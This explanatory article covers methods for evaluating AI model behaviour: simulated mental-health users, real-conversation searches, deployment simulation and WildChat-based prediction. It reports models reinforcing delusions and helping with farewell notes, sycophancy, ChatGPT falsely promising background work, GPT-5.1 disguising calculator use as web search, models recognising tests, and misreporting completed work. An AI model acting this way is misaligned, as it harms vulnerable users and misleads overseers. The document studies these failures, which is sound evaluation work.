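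In a study published in August 2026, Transluce ran a controlled comparison of how 77 model variants behave in mental health conversations. The variants came from eight developers and were released between May 2024 and July 2026. The researchers created 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and had them hold more than 50,000 conversations with the models, or about four per user with each variant if divided evenly. Automated judges scored 14 behaviors that Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Using the same simulated users for every model lets researchers compare versions, which is hard with real conversations because no two are the same.

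GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of the simulated conversations, compared with about 2% to 36% for the newest models. The newest models also almost never endorsed suicide, and they directed users to human support more often than older models did. A finding about a 2024 model can therefore be badly out of date two years later. But the newest models' rates of reinforcing delusions or mania still differed by a factor of up to 18, so a recent release date isn't enough reason to trust a model.

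Recent models had improved, but they still helped with creative writing about suicide when details suggested that users were writing about themselves, and they sometimes helped write farewell notes. Transluce found that many of the remaining problems arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. A developer can test this description in other settings, such as requests for help with a will, which makes it more useful than "fails in mental health conversations".

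Many of the simulated users represent difficult cases, so these percentages don't show how often real conversations go wrong. The product around a model can also change its behavior. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access to compare their consumer apps with the programming interfaces (APIs) that outside evaluators normally use. The apps weren't generally safer than the APIs, apart from showing banners that list sources of help. The companies no longer offer the older models in their apps, so Transluce could test those models only through APIs. Those results may differ from what users experienced at the time.

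The system behind a model's name can change. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that behavior at the same API endpoint (the address to which a tester sends prompts) completely reversed within two months. Evaluators should record the date, the exact version and the interface, and rerun an old test before attributing a difference to a new model.

The test setup can also create a difference between versions. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points below the older GPT-5 Codex. Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) describes a rerun in which the gap was 11.4 points. The newer model ran out of time on 49% of its attempts, compared with 29% for the older one, and the instructions didn't include a time limit. On tasks where neither model ran out of time, the newer model led by 7 points. That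 subset probably favors quick tasks, so the lead doesn't prove that the newer model is better overall. It does show that the original finding, that the newer model is worse at these tasks, shouldn't be applied to a setting without the time limit.

### Finding failures in real conversations

A developer can search real conversations instead of simulating them. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this with conversations from users whose settings allow it. A language model looks for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, then assesses whether ChatGPT caused the change. Another step groups the results by theme. Conversations with a worsening mood were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's written rules for its models.

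Many of the failures depend on events that a test writer would struggle to invent:

- A user felt an earthquake and asked where it had been centered. ChatGPT relied on outdated sources, described a different earthquake, and repeated its answer when the user objected.
- A user asked for a spreadsheet macro in ambiguous words. The code deleted entire rows, and the mistake became apparent only after the user had run it and lost the data.
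- ChatGPT promised to work in the background and gave delivery times. The user waited for hours before it admitted that it couldn't do the task.
- ChatGPT ended eight replies in a row with the same offer of help. One such offer would have been harmless.

The method also found known differences between models without anyone telling the judges what to expect. Compared with GPT-4o, GPT-5 had more problems with conversational tone but made fewer untrue statements. GPT-5.1 was better than GPT-5 at following instructions and keeping a conversation flowing. These results matched public complaints and OpenAI's own tests. This agreement supports the method, but it doesn't show how many unfamiliar failures the judges missed.

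Looking for drops in users' mood is a poor way to find failures that users enjoy. The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 might have improved many users' mood, so this search could have missed those conversations. Mood can also fall for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. A company should therefore also read a random sample of conversations, including ones that seem to go well.

Three kinds of evidence suggest that models have become better at handling vulnerable users since GPT-4o. Transluce found this improvement with simulated users. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* found less sycophancy and less reinforcement of delusions in ChatGPT-5 than in ChatGPT-4o in tests of the chat interface itself. Sheahan's findings from real conversations are more indirect, but they are consistent with models responding better to signs of distress. Because the three use different measures, they are better evidence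 that models improved than of how much.

### Making a simulated test more like real use

A simulation can imitate real use closely enough to predict what will happen, or vary the conditions to show which of them cause a behavior. Transluce's simulated users do some of both. To make them more realistic, Transluce obtained information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people discuss mental health with ChatGPT and Claude. According to *AI safety gaps* (Fried and Mills, 2026), the companies scanned a week of chats and sent anonymized patterns, not the conversations themselves. Outsiders therefore have to trust the companies' summaries, although Transluce has published a dataset that describes the usage.

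OpenAI can go further because it has the conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) explains its procedure:

1. Take recent conversations with an existing model and remove details that identify the users.
2. Delete the existing model's last reply and have the new model write one instead.
3. Have a judge look for unwanted behaviors and calculate how often each occurs.
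4. After the release, measure the same rates in real conversations and compare.

Most simulations lack the last step. OpenAI analyzed about 1.3 million conversations across several GPT-5 models and, for GPT-5.4, recorded its predictions for 20 behaviors in advance. Across all the models, the median error was a factor of 1.5. If a behavior occurred 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical prediction would be about 7 or 15. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger, which limits how far a developer can rely on any single forecast. OpenAI traced many of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real systems, such as web searches that return something new, more than to changes in what users asked.

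Real conversations also reduce the risk that a model behaves well because it recognizes a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with almost 100% of the examples in traditional benchmarks. Those benchmarks included coding tests with mostly synthetic examples, so the difference may be smaller for well-made conversations with simulated users.

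In a retrospective analysis, the method also exposed a behavior nobody had specified, in which GPT-5.1 had learned to use a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this to the user as a web search. OpenAI says its automated review of simulated conversations would have caught this before release. This was the only new kind of misbehavior OpenAI identified in the ChatGPT conversations it studied, so it gives little idea of how many others the review would catch.

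### Can outsiders do the same?

Most evaluators can't see a company's private conversations, but they can use public ones. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) repeated the procedure with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, whose users had agreed to make them public. They had five OpenAI models write new final replies, measured 19 unwanted behaviors, and compared the rates with those in recent private conversations.

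Although the WildChat conversations date from 2023 and 2024, the predicted rates were off by a factor of only about three on average, and 95% of them were off by less than a factor of about 11. The real rates ranged over a factor of about 10,000, so the predictions are accurate enough to distinguish common failures from rare ones. Testing with WildChat also revealed the calculator behavior in GPT-5.1, at a rate similar to the real one, even though the original conversations came from much older models.

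Outside evaluators usually can't read a model's private reasoning. Hiding it from the judge raised the average error only slightly, from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. Hiding the reasoning mattered much more for behaviors such as concealing uncertainty, where the evidence may appear only in the reasoning.

Public chats worked far less well for six behaviors connected with tools and long tasks, such as lying about a tool or misreporting what work is complete. The errors for these behaviors were about 37 times as large as for the others. About two-thirds of the WildChat sample had no more than two messages from the user, and 3% were only a greeting, so it contains little that resembles an AI agent's work. OpenAI simulated its own coding agents by having another model imitate the responses of their tools. At first, a model could easily tell simulated sessions from real ones. The two became almost indistinguishable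 after OpenAI gave the imitating model the original session, the code and a record of past tool responses, but outsiders rarely have such records.

Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies by having GPT-5.4 look for any misbehavior in their replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts. For the 11 models that also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated testing agent, the two rankings were nearly identical, with a rank correlation of 0.97. This is surprising because Petri creates artificial, high-stakes situations, while WildChat consists mostly of ordinary requests. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that a model's behavior in ordinary chats may predict its behavior in dangerous situations, or that Petri's overall score may depend mostly on ordinary faults, such as made-up facts. If the second explanation is right, the agreement is little evidence about dangerous behavior.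 GPT-5.4 may also favor OpenAI's models, and replacing it with the older o3 doesn't rule this out, because o3 is also from OpenAI.

Evaluators can measure the rate of a behavior found with any of the discovery tools on WildChat in the same way, leaving out conversations that the search itself used. Finding no cases in a sample of 100,000 doesn't rule out a behavior that occurs in fewer than about 0.003% of replies. OpenAI puts the limit of its larger simulations at about one in 200,000 messages and recommends targeted searches for anything rarer.
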